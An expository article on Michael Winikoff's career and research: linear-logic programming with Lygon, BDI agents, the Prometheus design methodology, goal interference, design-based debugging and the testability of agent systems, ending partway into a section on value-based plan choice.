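# Michael Winikoff: career and work on software agents

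## Who Michael Winikoff is, and his start in logic programming in Melbourne

Michael Winikoff is a computer scientist and a professor in the School of Information Management at Victoria University of Wellington, New Zealand. He studies how to design, program and test software agents, and how to make their behaviour explainable. He says the overall aim of his research is to find better ways of creating software. He thinks he is perhaps best known for Prometheus, a step-by-step method for designing agent systems that he developed with Lin Padgham at RMIT University in Melbourne. He came to agents from logic programming, and until about 2000 nearly everything he published was about logic or formal specification.

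His own page and his staff profile at Victoria University of Wellington, together with the addresses on his early papers, yield this outline:

- 1994 to 1997: doctorate at the University of Melbourne, where he was still publishing in 1998
- by 2000, until 2008: RMIT University, latterly as Associate Professor in the School of Computer Science and IT
- September 2008 to 2019: University of Otago, first in the Higher Education Development Centre and from September 2009 in the Department of Information Science, which he headed from February 2011 to December 2016
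- since June 2019: Victoria University of Wellington, with a term as Head of School from February 2021 to February 2025

### What an agent is, and how a BDI agent works

An agent is software that senses its surroundings, pursues goals and acts without step-by-step human direction. In *30 Years of Engineering Multi-Agent Systems*, slides for a November 2025 talk, Winikoff (2025) used the NASA spacecraft Deep Space 1 as his example. Its operators sent high-level goals instead of detailed commands, and the onboard control software made its own plans using information about the craft's state. Winikoff describes the software as situated (it sits in an environment), autonomous, proactive (it pursues goals), reactive (it responds when something goes wrong) and social (it could request help from people on the ground). A multi-agent system consists of several interacting agents.

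Most of Winikoff's work concerns the BDI agent, a design named after beliefs, desires and intentions. The ideas go back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, and in the early 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned them into a logic and a software architecture. James Harland, a computer scientist at RMIT, was Winikoff's main early co-author. In *Agents via Mixed-mode Computation in Linear Logic*, Harland and Winikoff (2001) define beliefs as the agent's information about its environment, desires as the objectives it is to accomplish, and intentions as its currently chosen course of action. The programmer supplies a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a body of actions and sub-goals, and a context condition that must be true before the agent may choose that plan.

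Winikoff's slides show this at work on a small problem, getting home. The agent has four plans:

| Plan | Goal | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | get home | it is not raining | walk home |
| 2 | get home | it is raining | sub-goal: catch a bus home |
| 3 | get home | the agent has a bicycle | cycle home |
| 4 | catch a bus home | always true | walk to the station, check whether a bus is due, wait, board |

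This can be drawn as a goal-plan tree, with the goal at the top, Plans 1 to 3 below it, and the bus sub-goal and Plan 4 under Plan 2.

It is raining when the agent takes on the goal of getting home. The context condition of Plan 1 is false, which leaves the bus or the bicycle. The agent selects Plan 2, which creates the sub-goal of catching a bus, and for that it selects Plan 4. It walks to the station and finds that no bus is near, so Plan 4 fails. Because there is no other plan for catching a bus, the sub-goal fails, and so does Plan 2. The agent still has the goal of getting home, so it tests the context conditions again. The rain has stopped, so Plan 1 now applies, and the agent walks.

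The sequence of walking to the station, giving up and walking home comes from four short plans and a change in the weather, without anyone having to write a procedure for it. This is why Winikoff calls goals and plans a compact way of expressing many possible behaviours. The recovery is still fairly crude. According to Harland and Winikoff, when a plan fails, a BDI agent looks for an alternative without investigating why it failed, and if every alternative fails, the plan one level up fails too.

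### Logic programming and linear logic

Winikoff's publication list begins with his 1993 honours thesis at Melbourne, *Strictness Analysis - Another Method*. Strictness analysis is a technique for compilers of "lazy" languages, which delay computing a value until it is needed. The compiler works out which values a function is certain to need, so that the program can compute them straight away. Winikoff spent most of his doctoral years on a different kind of language, and understanding what was new about it requires some background on Prolog.

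In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by searching for a proof. Prolog is the standard language of this kind. Suppose the facts list the edges of a graph, which are links between points. Two rules then define a path: an edge from X to Y is a path, and so is an edge from X to some Z followed by a path from Z to Y. To find whether there is a path from a to c, Prolog looks for a rule that could prove it, then tries to prove that rule's conditions, and so on until it reaches the facts. This is called backward chaining.

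Prolog rests on classical logic, in which a fact remains available however many times a proof uses it. That is right for mathematics and wrong for money. In linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard published in 1987, an assumption is a resource that a proof has to use exactly once. Winikoff and Harland (1995), in *Implementation and development Issues for the Linear Logic Programming Language Lygon*, explain it with a child's pocket money. Classically, "dollar and dollar" is equivalent to "dollar". In linear logic dollar ⊗ dollar means two dollars, and the rules

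dollar ⊸ drink  
dollar ⊸ sweets

each consume a dollar to produce something else. Two dollars therefore yield drink ⊗ sweets, but never three packets of sweets. Nor do they yield a single drink and nothing more, because one dollar would be left over.

Two refinements make the logic practical. The sign ! marks a resource as reusable without limit, and the price rules above should carry it, since buying one drink does not use up the price list. Linear logic also has a second kind of "and", written &. One dollar is not enough for drink ⊗ sweets, but it is enough for drink & sweets, which lets the buyer choose either one.

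### Lygon

Lygon is a programming language built on this logic. Harland and David Pym, of Queen Mary and Westfield College in London, did the original design. Winikoff (1996), in *Hitch Hiker’s Guide to Lygon 0.7*, dates the first theoretical work to the second half of 1990. The language was named over dinner in late 1992, after a street of restaurants near the University of Melbourne. An implementation followed in 1993, but faults in its rules of execution took until early 1994 to fix. Judging by the papers he co-wrote, Winikoff worked mainly on implementing the language and finding uses for it.

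Harland, Pym and Winikoff, in *Programming in Lygon*, describe the language as a strict extension of pure Prolog, so every pure Prolog program still runs. Lygon adds facts that a computation must use exactly once, and with them a logical account of changing state and a form of concurrency. For example, a one-line Lygon rule can flip a light switch by replacing the fact "off" with "on", or the reverse, whereas in pure Prolog "off" would stay true.

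Use-once facts come at a price, which appears as soon as a goal has two parts. The rule for ⊗ runs:

from Γ₁ ⊢ A and Γ₂ ⊢ B, conclude Γ₁, Γ₂ ⊢ A ⊗ B

where ⊢ means "proves" and each Γ is a collection of resources. A system that searches backwards starts from the bottom line. It has one pile of resources and must divide it between A and B, and the rule gives no hint how. With n distinct resources there are 2ⁿ ways to do it, so twenty facts already allow more than a million divisions, and the sub-goals may need dividing again.

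Winikoff and Harland avoid this by splitting the resources lazily, a method they took from Lolli, an earlier linear-logic language by Hodas and Miller. The interpreter makes all the resources available to the first sub-goal, then passes whatever is left to the second. To prove p ⊗ q from the resources p and q, it first proves p with both available, which leaves q unused, and then proves q from q. Nothing remains, so the proof is complete, and the interpreter never had to guess how to divide the resources.

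Lygon covers a larger part of linear logic than Lolli does, and the trick needs safeguards there. For example, the goal p & q has no proof from the same two resources, since each half would leave one resource unused. Without them, a lazy interpreter would still prove p with q left over, prove q with p left over, and report success. Winikoff and Harland therefore require both halves of an & to return the same leftovers. They also allow a formula to pass from one side of a ⊗ to the other only if it existed when the interpreter split the goal.

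A Lygon goal can also contain several formulas, and the order in which the interpreter tackles them can determine whether it finds a proof. *A Survey of Linear Logic Programming* describes Harland and Pym's approach to such goals as the weaker of two, because it requires only that some formula in the goal be reducible, while the rival language Forum requires this of all of them. The weaker test admits many fragments of linear logic, some with complex execution behaviour. Harland, Pym and Winikoff see this breadth as a merit, and suggest that Lygon may be the largest first-order language their method can produce. Both descriptions seem fair, but the design did have a drawback. Winikoff himself remarked that Lygon programs typically backtrack even more than Prolog programs, which made an ordinary tracing debugger a poor fit.

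### A Lygon program that finds paths

The clearest case for the language is a graph with a loop in it. Winikoff and Harland (1996), in *Some Applications of the Linear Logic Programming Language Lygon*, use four edges that form a ring: a to b, b to c, c to d, and d back to a. If a Prolog program has to return each route as a list of points, it will go round the ring for ever and produce infinitely many routes. The Lygon version loads the edges as use-once facts and needs three rules. The first covers a trip of one edge:

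`trip(X,Y,[X,Y]) <- edge(X,Y).`

The list in square brackets is the route, and applying the rule uses up the edge. Longer trips take one edge and continue from wherever it leads:

`trip(X,Y,[X|P]) <- edge(X,Z) * trip(Z,Y,P).`

Here `*` is the keyboard form of ⊗, and `[X|P]` is the list P with X put in front. As they stand, these two rules find only trips that use every edge, because linear logic tolerates no leftovers. The third rule relaxes that:

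`path(X,Y,P) <- top * trip(X,Y,P).`

The constant `top` succeeds with any resources whatever, so it absorbs the edges that a trip does not need.

To find all paths that start at a, the program uses up the only edge leaving a and arrives at b. Lazy splitting passes the other three edges on to the rest of the path. The path can end at b or continue to c, then d, then back to a, which gives four answers: a-b, a-b-c, a-b-c-d and a-b-c-d-a. The search stops back at a because the only edge leaving it has already been used. The programmer doesn't need to treat the loop specially or keep a list of visited edges.

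Winikoff and Harland acknowledged that Lygon had no direct test for whether any facts of a given kind remained, and no built-in way to collect all the answers to a query. They therefore left out a program for the travelling salesman problem (finding the cheapest round trip through every point) that would otherwise have been easy to write. They also applied the language to planning puzzles. In one, about shooting a turkey, loading the gun replaces the fact "unloaded" with "loaded", and shooting replaces "loaded" and "alive" with "unloaded" and "dead". Agents also take actions that change the world, and the paper closes by suggesting that languages like Lygon might suit agent-oriented programming.

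### Specifications that run

Before he took that up, Winikoff worked with Ed Kazmierczak and Philip Dart at Melbourne on a more practical use of logic. Software engineers can use Z, a mathematical notation, to specify what a system must do, but Z is not a programming language, and a precise specification can still describe the wrong system. "Animating" a specification means running it as a prototype to see how it behaves. In February 1998 Winikoff, Dart and Kazmierczak, in *Rapid Prototyping using Formal Specifications*, examined the obstacles to using a logic program as the prototype: infinite sets of data, functions that no computer can calculate, and relations that do not indicate which values are inputs and which are outputs. According to Winikoff's publication list, the paper was the highest-scoring submission to that year's Australasian Computer Science Conference, as the 1995 paper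 on implementing Lygon had been in its year.

A method called Pipedream followed later in 1998. In *Verifying model oriented specifications through animation*, Kazmierczak, Winikoff and Dart (1998) concede that running a specification gives less assurance than automated reasoning about it would, but argue that this assurance is adequate for most projects and takes much less effort. A journal article in 2000, with Leon Sterling as a fourth author, continued the work.

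### Agents in linear logic

By 2000 Winikoff had joined Harland at RMIT, and the two began programming agents in linear logic. They admitted that a cynic might accuse them of "making things look like nails when one only has a hammer", but they also complained that few people could use BDI systems. The theory described beliefs, desires and intentions in a difficult temporal logic, while the working systems used events and running plans. Most successful applications were built by the systems' own developers or by teams with a BDI expert. Undergraduates, by contrast, could learn Prolog from a few good examples.

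Their central idea is that a goal and a plan are two parts of one clause, G ← P. The head G is what to achieve, and the body P is a reasonable way to try to achieve it. In the example of the journey home, Plan 2 would be a clause with "get home" as its head and "catch a bus home" as its body. Their own example is a thirsty person who can drink lemonade or water. If a vending machine appears, the programmer adds one more clause for getting lemonade and changes nothing else.

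Backward chaining can break goals down in this way, but it only starts when somebody poses a goal. A program that watches the stock market for a sudden fall has to work in the other direction, from new facts to their consequences, which is forward chaining. Harland, Pym and Winikoff, in *Forward and Backward Chaining in Linear Logic*, had supplied a single proof system for both in 2000. The 2001 proposal uses it to write a whole agent as one line:

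events, actions, beliefs, !plans ⊢ goals

Beliefs are resources that can be used only once because they change, while plans are marked with ! because the agent can reuse them. The agent acts proactively by backward chaining on its goals and reactively by forward chaining on events and actions.

Forward chaining is awkward in linear logic because applying a rule uses up the facts it draws on. Given one dollar and two rules, each for buying a different item with a dollar, classical reasoning can apply both rules and keep every conclusion. A linear program has to choose, because applying either rule spends the dollar. The order of the rules therefore becomes part of the program's meaning, which Harland and Winikoff addressed in a 2002 follow-up, *Language Design Issues for Agents based on Linear Logic*. They give events and actions precedence over planning. They suggest first applying rules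 that draw on separate facts, one at a time, so that the agent can still respond if its surroundings change. The agent should stop applying rules when the goal holds, not when no rule applies, since a pair of rules that turn p into q and q into p would run forever.

They found failed actions harder to handle, because an interpreter can undo a step in a proof but an agent can't undo an action such as pouring a drink. In 2001 the two wanted to rule out backtracking over actions already performed, even if the system then missed some proofs. A year later they accepted both backtracking over actions and retrying failed goals as counterintuitive but reasonable in a changing world. They also hadn't settled where intentions, the I in BDI, fit in, and guessed that the search strategy might fill that role. They called the 2002 paper a tentative first step in an ambitious programme. A journal version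 of the 2001 proposal appeared in 2004. The last paper on Winikoff's list with linear logic in its title, written with Duc Q. Pham and Harland, dates from 2007.

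## RMIT University: designing agents with Lin Padgham

Besides using linear logic, Winikoff responded to the shortage of people who could build BDI systems by trying to simplify agent design. In *Simplifying the Development of Intelligent Agents*, Winikoff, Padgham and Harland (2001) wrote that agent software was still scarce in the marketplace, largely because it took training and skill to write. They proposed a small set of design concepts based on an agent's properties: percepts (incoming information) and actions because it is situated, events because it is reactive, goals because it is proactive, and messages because it is social.

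Lin Padgham is the first author of the main Prometheus papers and of the book that followed. John Thangarajah, another RMIT colleague, led the papers on how an agent's goals interact and later worked on the design tool. Winikoff (2008) covered the group's work on reasoning about goals and on making agents easier to develop in *Agents at RMIT*, a seminar he gave that April while on sabbatical at the University of Otago.

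The group also had a commercial partner in Melbourne, Agent Oriented Software, which sold JACK, a platform for building BDI agents in an extended form of Java. The company worked with Padgham and Winikoff on Prometheus for several years, supported the research on goals, and later joined them in a project with the Australian Bureau of Meteorology.

### Prometheus, step by step

Padgham and Winikoff set out the method in *Prometheus* in 2002. They wanted a process that undergraduates and industry practitioners could follow without a background in agents. Many existing methods treated an agent as a black box so that they would apply to any kind of agent. Padgham and Winikoff thought it was worth giving up this generality to offer developers much more detailed guidance, so they assumed that agents have goals, beliefs, plans and events. This makes the last phase less useful to anyone building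 a different sort of agent, though the earlier phases suit any multi-agent system.

There are three phases, and developers go round them repeatedly, shifting their effort towards the later ones. The running example is an online bookstore.

System specification starts with the boundary between the system and the world. The bookstore's percepts include a customer arriving at the site, an order, and an email from a supplier. Its actions are bank transactions, emails and delivery orders. Some percepts need no response, such as when a soccer-playing robot's camera shows the ball where the robot expected it, but a ball in an unexpected place is an event.

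The developer then divides what the system should do into narrow "functionalities" and fills in a form for each. One of the bookstore's functionalities is the welcomer, which greets customers when they log in. Its form lists the percept it responds to, its actions (such as pointing out special offers), the data it reads and writes, and the other functionalities it deals with, in this case none. The developer also writes scenarios, which are sample runs of the system. In one, a customer orders a book and chooses a delivery option, and the system checks the customer's card and places the order. The developer labels every step with the functionality responsible and the data involved. These labels allow the first cross-check, because if a step uses data that the functionality's form does not mention, either the form or the scenario is wrong.

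In architectural design, the developer decides which agents should exist. Functionalities are grouped into one agent if they use the same data or interact a lot, and kept separate if they are clearly unrelated or run on different hardware. The bookstore has four agents: a shop assistant, a cashier, a warehouse manager and a customer relations agent. The shop assistant combines five functionalities, including the welcomer, and the system creates a new shop assistant for each customer who arrives. Padgham and Winikoff suggest two quick tests of a grouping. An agent should have a simple name that covers everything it does without the word "and". A diagram linking the agents that communicate should have few links, because a design in which every agent depends on every other is hard to change.

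Each agent gets a form, which the developer checks against the forms of the functionalities inside it. The bookstore example shows why this check matters. The welcomer functionality reads data about special offers, but the published form for the shop assistant, which includes the welcomer, lists only user profiles and client orders. The paper also calls this agent both the shop assistant and the sales assistant, an inconsistency that the method's data dictionary, a running list of agreed names, is meant to prevent. These faults are small in a short example, but a large design would have many more places where such faults could go unnoticed.

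The main product of this phase is the system overview diagram, which shows the agents, the messages and events that connect them, and any shared data. The developer also works out the conversations between agents. Wherever a scenario passes from one agent to another, there must be a message between them. The book-buying scenario therefore becomes a diagram in which the shop assistant asks the warehouse about delivery and the cashier about the customer's card. That diagram shows a single course of events, so the developer generalises it into a protocol by asking what else could happen at each point. In the credit-check protocol, a merchant asks a bank to check a card, the bank requests the card details, the merchant supplies them, and the bank approves or rejects the card.

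In detailed design, the developer then specifies the internals of each agent. The warehouse manager has three "capabilities", or internal modules, for tracking stock, ordering new stock and arranging deliveries. Each may contain further capabilities, and the lowest level consists of plans, events and data. The form for a plan records the event that triggers it, its steps and its context condition. The form for an event records whether the designer expects it to be "covered" (at least one plan always applies) and "unambiguous" (never more than one does). Suppose the warehouse manager has one plan for delivering a book that is in stock and another for a book on order. Neither plan applies to a request for a book that is neither in stock nor on order, so the event is not covered. The developer also checks that the diagrams of adjacent levels agree. Every message that enters or leaves the warehouse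 manager in the system overview must also do so in the diagram of its internals.

### The book and the design tool

John Wiley and Sons published Padgham and Winikoff's *Developing Intelligent Agent Systems: A Practical Guide* in June 2004. Their method had changed a little since 2002, when they listed a clearer treatment of goals as future work. The process diagram that Winikoff still shows, and credits to the book, has system goals in the first phase. It also replaces "functionalities" with "roles", a word they had deliberately avoided in the 2002 paper because it meant something slightly different in work on teams of agents.

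Doing so many cross-checks by hand is tedious. Agent Oriented Software had already built a tool for drawing the diagrams and generating skeleton JACK code from them. At RMIT, Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff developed the Prometheus Design Tool, which they demonstrated in 2005 at AAMAS, the field's main conference. A 2007 demonstration of the tool covered protocols and code generation. Padgham, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2008) write in *Prometheus Design Tool* that it supports Prometheus but can also be used more generally.

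### When a finished plan is not enough

Prometheus relied on BDI platforms, most of which treated a goal as just an event that triggered plans. In 2002, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues pointed out in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* that an agent built this way has no record of what a goal is meant to achieve. It therefore can't tell whether it has achieved the goal, whether the goal has become impossible, or whether two goals conflict.

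They proposed writing a goal as

Goal(s, P, f)

where s is the condition that counts as success, P is a set of plans, and f is the condition for giving up. The agent first checks s and f. If s is true it stops and reports success, and if f is true it stops and reports failure. Otherwise it runs a plan from P while watching both conditions, and abandons the plan as soon as either comes true. If the plan ends, successfully or not, and neither condition holds, the agent starts again.

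Their example is a hungry cat. Here s is "there is food where I am", f is "there is no food anywhere", and P contains ways of finding food. The cat sees food on a table and jumps on to a chair to reach it, but somebody moves the chair. When this plan fails, the cat keeps its goal and plans a new route along a shelf. It finds other food on the shelf, which makes s true, so it drops the rest of the plan and eats. In another version the person moves the food instead, and the cat carries out its original plan and finds the table empty. An ordinary BDI agent would count the completed plan as success, but under the new rule the cat keeps looking.

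The rule depends heavily on f, because if neither condition ever comes true, the agent will pursue the goal for ever, as the formal definition explicitly allows. The programmer has to recognise in advance what would make a goal hopeless and express it as f, in terms of the agent's beliefs. The paper gave its rules as a small formal language, CAN, with a prototype interpreter in Prolog. Sardina and Padgham, at RMIT, later developed a language that combined goals of this kind with ordinary BDI goals and with planning ahead (*Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, 2007).

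### When one goal undoes another

An agent that represents what its goals are for can also compare them. Winikoff and colleagues distinguished the sub-goals that a goal must involve, whichever plans the agent picks, from those it might involve. If two goals must involve incompatible sub-goals, the agent has to choose between them. If they only might involve incompatible sub-goals, the agent can pursue both goals by choosing its plans carefully. A cat that wants both to eat and to scratch the table should eat the food on the table rather than the food on the shelf.

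Resources need separate treatment, because comparing sub-goals in pairs can miss a shortage. Suppose 50 units of energy are available, one goal needs 20, and another has two sub-goals that need 25 each. The first goal is compatible with either sub-goal alone, since 20 + 25 = 45, but all three together need 70 units, which is more than the 50 available.

*Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) deals with a conflict between goals that depends on timing. For example, a household robot might have two goals, to move a box into the garage and to lock up for the night. It opens the garage door and goes back for the box. Meanwhile, it shuts every open door as part of locking up, and it returns with the box to find the garage closed. The robot could have achieved both goals one after the other, but when it pursued them together,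 it did not keep the door open until it had moved the box inside.

Their method keeps a summary of the conditions each goal needs and its effects, again separating the definite from the possible. When the robot opens the garage door for the box, it marks "door open" as a condition to protect. Before it starts locking up, it checks the summary, finds that locking up would close the door, and waits until the box is inside. The same group also published a method for taking advantage of goals that help each other, for instance by stopping once for petrol on a trip that serves two purposes.

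In *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008) warned that the summaries could grow exponentially, and avoided them by using Petri nets, a notation for concurrent processes. They also noted that Thangarajah and his colleagues had tested each type of reasoning separately, and that nobody had published results for all of them running together. An agent with many goals would presumably need them all.

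### Debugging from the design

In *Debugging Multi-Agent Systems Using Design Artifacts*, Poutakidis, Padgham and Winikoff (2002) used design documents to debug agent systems. Developers often stop looking at these documents once the code runs. Existing debuggers for agents mostly displayed the messages that agents exchanged and left the programmer to spot what was wrong. The RMIT group added a debugging agent, which receives a copy of every message and compares it with the protocols from the design.

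The debugging agent stores each protocol as a Petri net. Tokens on the net mark how far a conversation has got, and each message adds a token that should allow the net to move to its next state. In the credit-check protocol, the bank must ask for the card details before it decides. If it approves the card straight away, the net cannot move, and the debugging agent reports which agent received the unexpected message, which protocol it was following and which messages would have been legal. Petri nets suit this job because they can represent a protocol that is in several states at once, for example when the bank may send a rejection and a fraud warning in either order.

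Sending the copies takes time, which could alter the behaviour of a system that depends on precise timing. The method also measures the program against its design, so it won't reveal errors in the design. A later chapter, *Debugging and Testing of Multi-Agent Systems using Design Artefacts* (Poutakidis, Winikoff and colleagues, 2009), extended the checks to whether events had the number of applicable plans the designer intended. It also described a companion tool that generates tests for an agent's individual parts.

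### Looser conversations

A protocol is useful to a debugger because it rules out everything it does not list. That also makes it rigid, and Winikoff spent much of his later time at RMIT looking for alternatives. His 2025 slides use the example of a purchase with six messages: a request, a quote, an acceptance, the goods, a payment and a receipt. When the order of the messages is only partly constrained, the diagram of possible exchanges has sixteen states.

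Commitment machines, which Pınar Yolum and Munindar Singh introduced, describe such a purchase by what each party owes the other. A quote commits the merchant to supply the goods if the customer accepts the price. Acceptance commits the customer to pay if the goods arrive. The parties can then proceed however they like, and may stop whenever neither has an outstanding commitment. For example, the merchant can send the goods early without anyone having to change the protocol. Winikoff published improvements to the idea with Wei Liu and Harland in 2004. In 2006 and 2007 he published papers on designing and implementing such interactions, including with commitment machines distributed among the agents.

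Hermes, which he developed with Christopher Cheong from 2005, starts from goals instead. The designer first specifies the agents' shared goals, then the actions that could achieve them, and finally the messages. If an action fails, the agents can try another way to reach the same goal, much as a single BDI agent does when a plan fails. Cheong and Winikoff presented Hermes as an extension of Prometheus and were still publishing on interaction design in 2013.

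### Weather alerts

The group's work had outside users at the Bureau of Meteorology. *Agent-Based Alerting for Forecasters*, by Dance, Gorman and colleagues, describes a system built in JACK that compares forecasts for the area around an airport with readings from automatic weather stations. When the two disagree, it alerts the forecaster responsible, who can issue a correction. Checking for such discrepancies continuously by hand would take a great deal of labour.

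The developers wanted the system to be easy to extend, and tested this by adding alerts for volcanic ash. A new component read emails from the advisory centre in Darwin, searched them for fragments such as "volcan" and "erupt" together with the name of a volcano in the region, and passed any match to a new agent. This took about two days. Adding thunderstorm alerts from radar data took just over a week.

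Agents were only part of the reason. Each component subscribed to the alerts it needed for a limited period and then had to renew, so developers could replace one component without stopping the rest, and the system reconnected itself after a sustained network fault. A general-purpose data format let new kinds of reading pass through old components. Neither feature depends on beliefs, desires or intentions. Aviation forecasters who tried the system commented mostly on the screen display, and complained that they couldn't restrict alerts to their own region or change the thresholds. The team's 2003 paper was titled *A deployed multi agent system for meteorological alerts*, but Mathieson, Dance and colleagues still described the system as experimental in *An Open Meteorological Alerting System* in 2004, so "pilot" is probably the fairest word for it.

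### Do such methods help?

Much of the early evidence for Prometheus came from the classroom. Padgham and Winikoff reported that a third-year class had used it to design and build working agent systems in JACK. A second-year student, given a description of the method and deliberately little help, built an agent system to run a simulated manufacturing cell over one summer. By 2004 they reported that third-year students could build reasonable agent systems in a one-semester course, which graduate students had previously found challenging. This is decent evidence that beginners can use the method, which was its purpose, but weaker evidence that the method caused their success, since there was no comparison class and the students learned it from its inventors.

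The debugging work went further by measuring results. Poutakidis and colleagues found that developers with the debugging tool fixed significantly more bugs and took less time. That supports keeping design documents and using them, though it doesn't show that Prometheus produces better designs than another method would.

In 2006 Steve Benfield and two colleagues at Agentis Software, a company that sold agent technology, claimed that BDI technology within a suitable architecture raised developers' productivity by an average of 350%. They put the gain in overall project productivity at 368%, based on 2.11 function points (a measure of how much a program does) against an expected 0.45. The arithmetic is right, but the baseline is an expectation, not the output of a second team doing the same job without agents. The figures also didn't come from a test of Prometheus in particular. Winikoff lists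 the claim among the benefits in his slides and labels it unverified.

Henderson-Sellers, Tran and Debenham examined Prometheus from outside RMIT in *Incorporating Elements from the Prometheus Agent-Oriented Methodology in the OPEN Process Framework*. They worked at the University of Technology, Sydney, although Brian Henderson-Sellers had also edited workshop proceedings with Winikoff. Their framework was a collection of reusable pieces of software method, with about 160 tasks and 200 techniques, most of them from object-oriented development. They looked for what Prometheus would add to it and found three new tasks, two sub-tasks, one technique and four or five new design products (their paper gives both numbers), but no new developer roles or stages.

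The short list partly reflects how much the store already contained, including material from earlier agent methods. It also fits Padgham and Winikoff's own account, since they had claimed novelty only for the combination of features. Henderson-Sellers and his colleagues found a gap at the start of the process, where developers are supposed to identify percepts and actions but the documentation includes no specific technique for doing so. They did not test whether people who use Prometheus build better systems.

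## University of Otago: testing, values and trust

Winikoff moved to Otago in September 2008, a few months after his sabbatical there. He spent his first year in the Higher Education Development Centre and co-wrote papers on educational software, such as a simulation for pharmacy students. He then joined the Department of Information Science, which he later headed for almost six years.

Winikoff was also program co-chair of AAMAS in 2012 and general co-chair in 2017, when the conference met in São Paulo. He, Massimo Cossentino and Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni edited the proceedings of the first international workshop on Engineering Multi-Agent Systems (EMAS), held in St Paul, Minnesota, in 2013.

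At Otago, his research turned increasingly from how to build agents to how people could be confident in them. He often worked on this with Stephen Cranefield, a colleague in Information Science.

### Counting what an agent might do

Developers usually gain confidence in software by testing it, but many people suspected that agents behaved in too many different ways for testing to work. Winikoff and Cranefield tried to calculate how bad the problem was. They did some of the work during the sabbatical and issued a first version as a working paper that November (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2008). *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) presents the full analysis.

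They counted paths, which are the complete sequences of actions, successful or not, that an agent might carry out in pursuit of a goal. Each test follows one path, so covering every path takes at least as many tests as there are paths.

To make the counting possible, they assumed a very regular goal-plan tree. Every goal has j plans, and every plan has k sub-goals, except that the plans at the bottom contain only actions. If nothing ever fails, a goal with d layers of goals in its tree (counting itself) can succeed in n(d) ways, where

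n(d) = j · n(d−1)ᵏ and n(0) = 1

The agent picks one of j plans, which gives the factor j. It must then achieve all k sub-goals of that plan and can achieve each one in n(d−1) ways, which gives the factor n(d−1)^k. With two plans per goal and two sub-goals per plan, the formula gives 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 for one to four layers.

These numbers are large but not hopeless. They grow when actions can fail and the agent responds by trying another plan. Suppose a goal has two plans, each with one action, a or b. The agent may succeed with a, succeed with b, fail with a and then succeed with b, or fail with b and then succeed with a. It may also fail with both, in either order. That makes four successful paths and two failed ones.

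For a bigger tree, suppose each of a goal's two plans can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways. The goal can succeed in 2s + 2fs ways, because either the first plan tried works or it fails and the second works. It can fail in 2f² ways. If s and f are both 1, the goal can succeed in 4 ways and fail in 2. One layer up, each plan has two of these goals as sub-goals, with an action before, between and after them. Each plan can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways and fail in 31, because it may break down at any of its five steps. The goal above has 2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024 successful paths and 2 × 31² = 1,922 failed ones.

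| Layers of goals | Successful paths if nothing fails | Successful paths with failure handling | Failed paths with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | about 6.33 trillion | about 18.2 trillion |

The three-layer tree has only 62 actions, and a run without failures uses 13 of them. With three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan, failure handling raises the number of successful paths from about 1.6 million to about 10¹⁰⁷. Winikoff and Cranefield had expected many paths, but not that failure handling would add so many.

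Failure handling also makes agents robust. If each action in that larger three-layer tree has an independent 5% chance of failing, the agent fails at its main goal 72% of the time without failure handling and only 0.81% of the time with it. The lower figure assumes that the agent always has another plan it can use. If there is a 5% chance at each attempt that no plan applies, the failure rate rises to 12.8%. That is still much lower than 72%, but the programmer's choice of context conditions matters a lot.

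### Are the numbers realistic?

Real agents don't have perfectly regular trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield checked whether their totals might be misleading. They programmed two small trees in JACK and got exactly the paths their model predicted. When they counted only paths on which at most 10% of the actions failed, the larger tree still had about 10⁴⁸ successful paths.

Their one industrial case was a system at Daimler that used agents to manage business processes. Its tree had 57 goals and was far from regular. They calculated 294,912 successful paths without failure handling and between roughly 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with it, depending on whether they assumed one action or four in each plan. This is fewer than for a regular tree of similar size, but far more than anybody could test. The developers at Daimler had reported trouble finding context conditions that produced the right behaviour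 in all ten of their test scenarios.

An ordinary program of 62 statements without loops can have at most about 7 billion paths, and a typical one has far fewer. The agent with 62 actions has trillions, which supports the claim that agents are harder to test.

A more serious objection is that hardly anyone tests ordinary software by covering every path. Winikoff and Cranefield defended the standard by arguing that an agent's history affects what it does next. In the earlier example of the journey home, walking home after a wasted trip to the station differs from walking home at once. Still, they acknowledged that the standard was demanding.

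Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, therefore repeated the analysis with a much weaker requirement, that the tests use every branch of the program at least once. The three-layer tree with trillions of paths now needed only 141 tests, and the larger one 6,391. Turning off failure handling no longer made much difference. For three of the four sizes he compared, agents were still harder to test than ordinary programs of the same size, even when he allowed those programs a realistic number of exception handlers (code that deals with errors). For the other size, the ordinary program could need more tests.

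Branch coverage is generally considered the minimum. It checks that each plan gets used, but not that the plan works after every sequence of earlier failures. Justifying confidence in the smaller agent would therefore take somewhere between 141 and about 25 trillion tests, a range too wide to be much help to a tester. The 2017 result shows that the first paper's conclusion, that testing a whole BDI system is infeasible, depends heavily on what counts as enough testing.

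Winikoff and Cranefield found no easy solution. Developers could keep goal-plan trees small or disable failure handling, but would lose the flexibility and robustness that make BDI agents worth using. Mathematical verification looked promising, but could not yet handle agent systems of industrial size. As an alternative, they suggested treating agents rather like pilots and surgeons, whom we examine and certify without knowing how they will behave in every situation. Where a mistake could be disastrous, the surrounding system needs its own safeguards, such as a co-pilot.

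Later work has tried to choose tests better. In *A Behaviour-Driven Approach for Testing Requirements via User and System Stories* (2023), Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff adapted a mainstream practice in which developers write tests for expected behaviour before writing the code. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) covers another option, simulation.

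### Choosing a meal by values

When several plans are usable at once, a BDI agent needs a way to choose between them. Programmers often settle this by the order in which they list the plans. *No Pizza for You* (2017) proposed that the agent should instead choose according to its user's values. Cranefield and Winikoff wrote the paper with Virginia Dignum, then at TU Delft, and Frank Dignum, then at Utrecht University.

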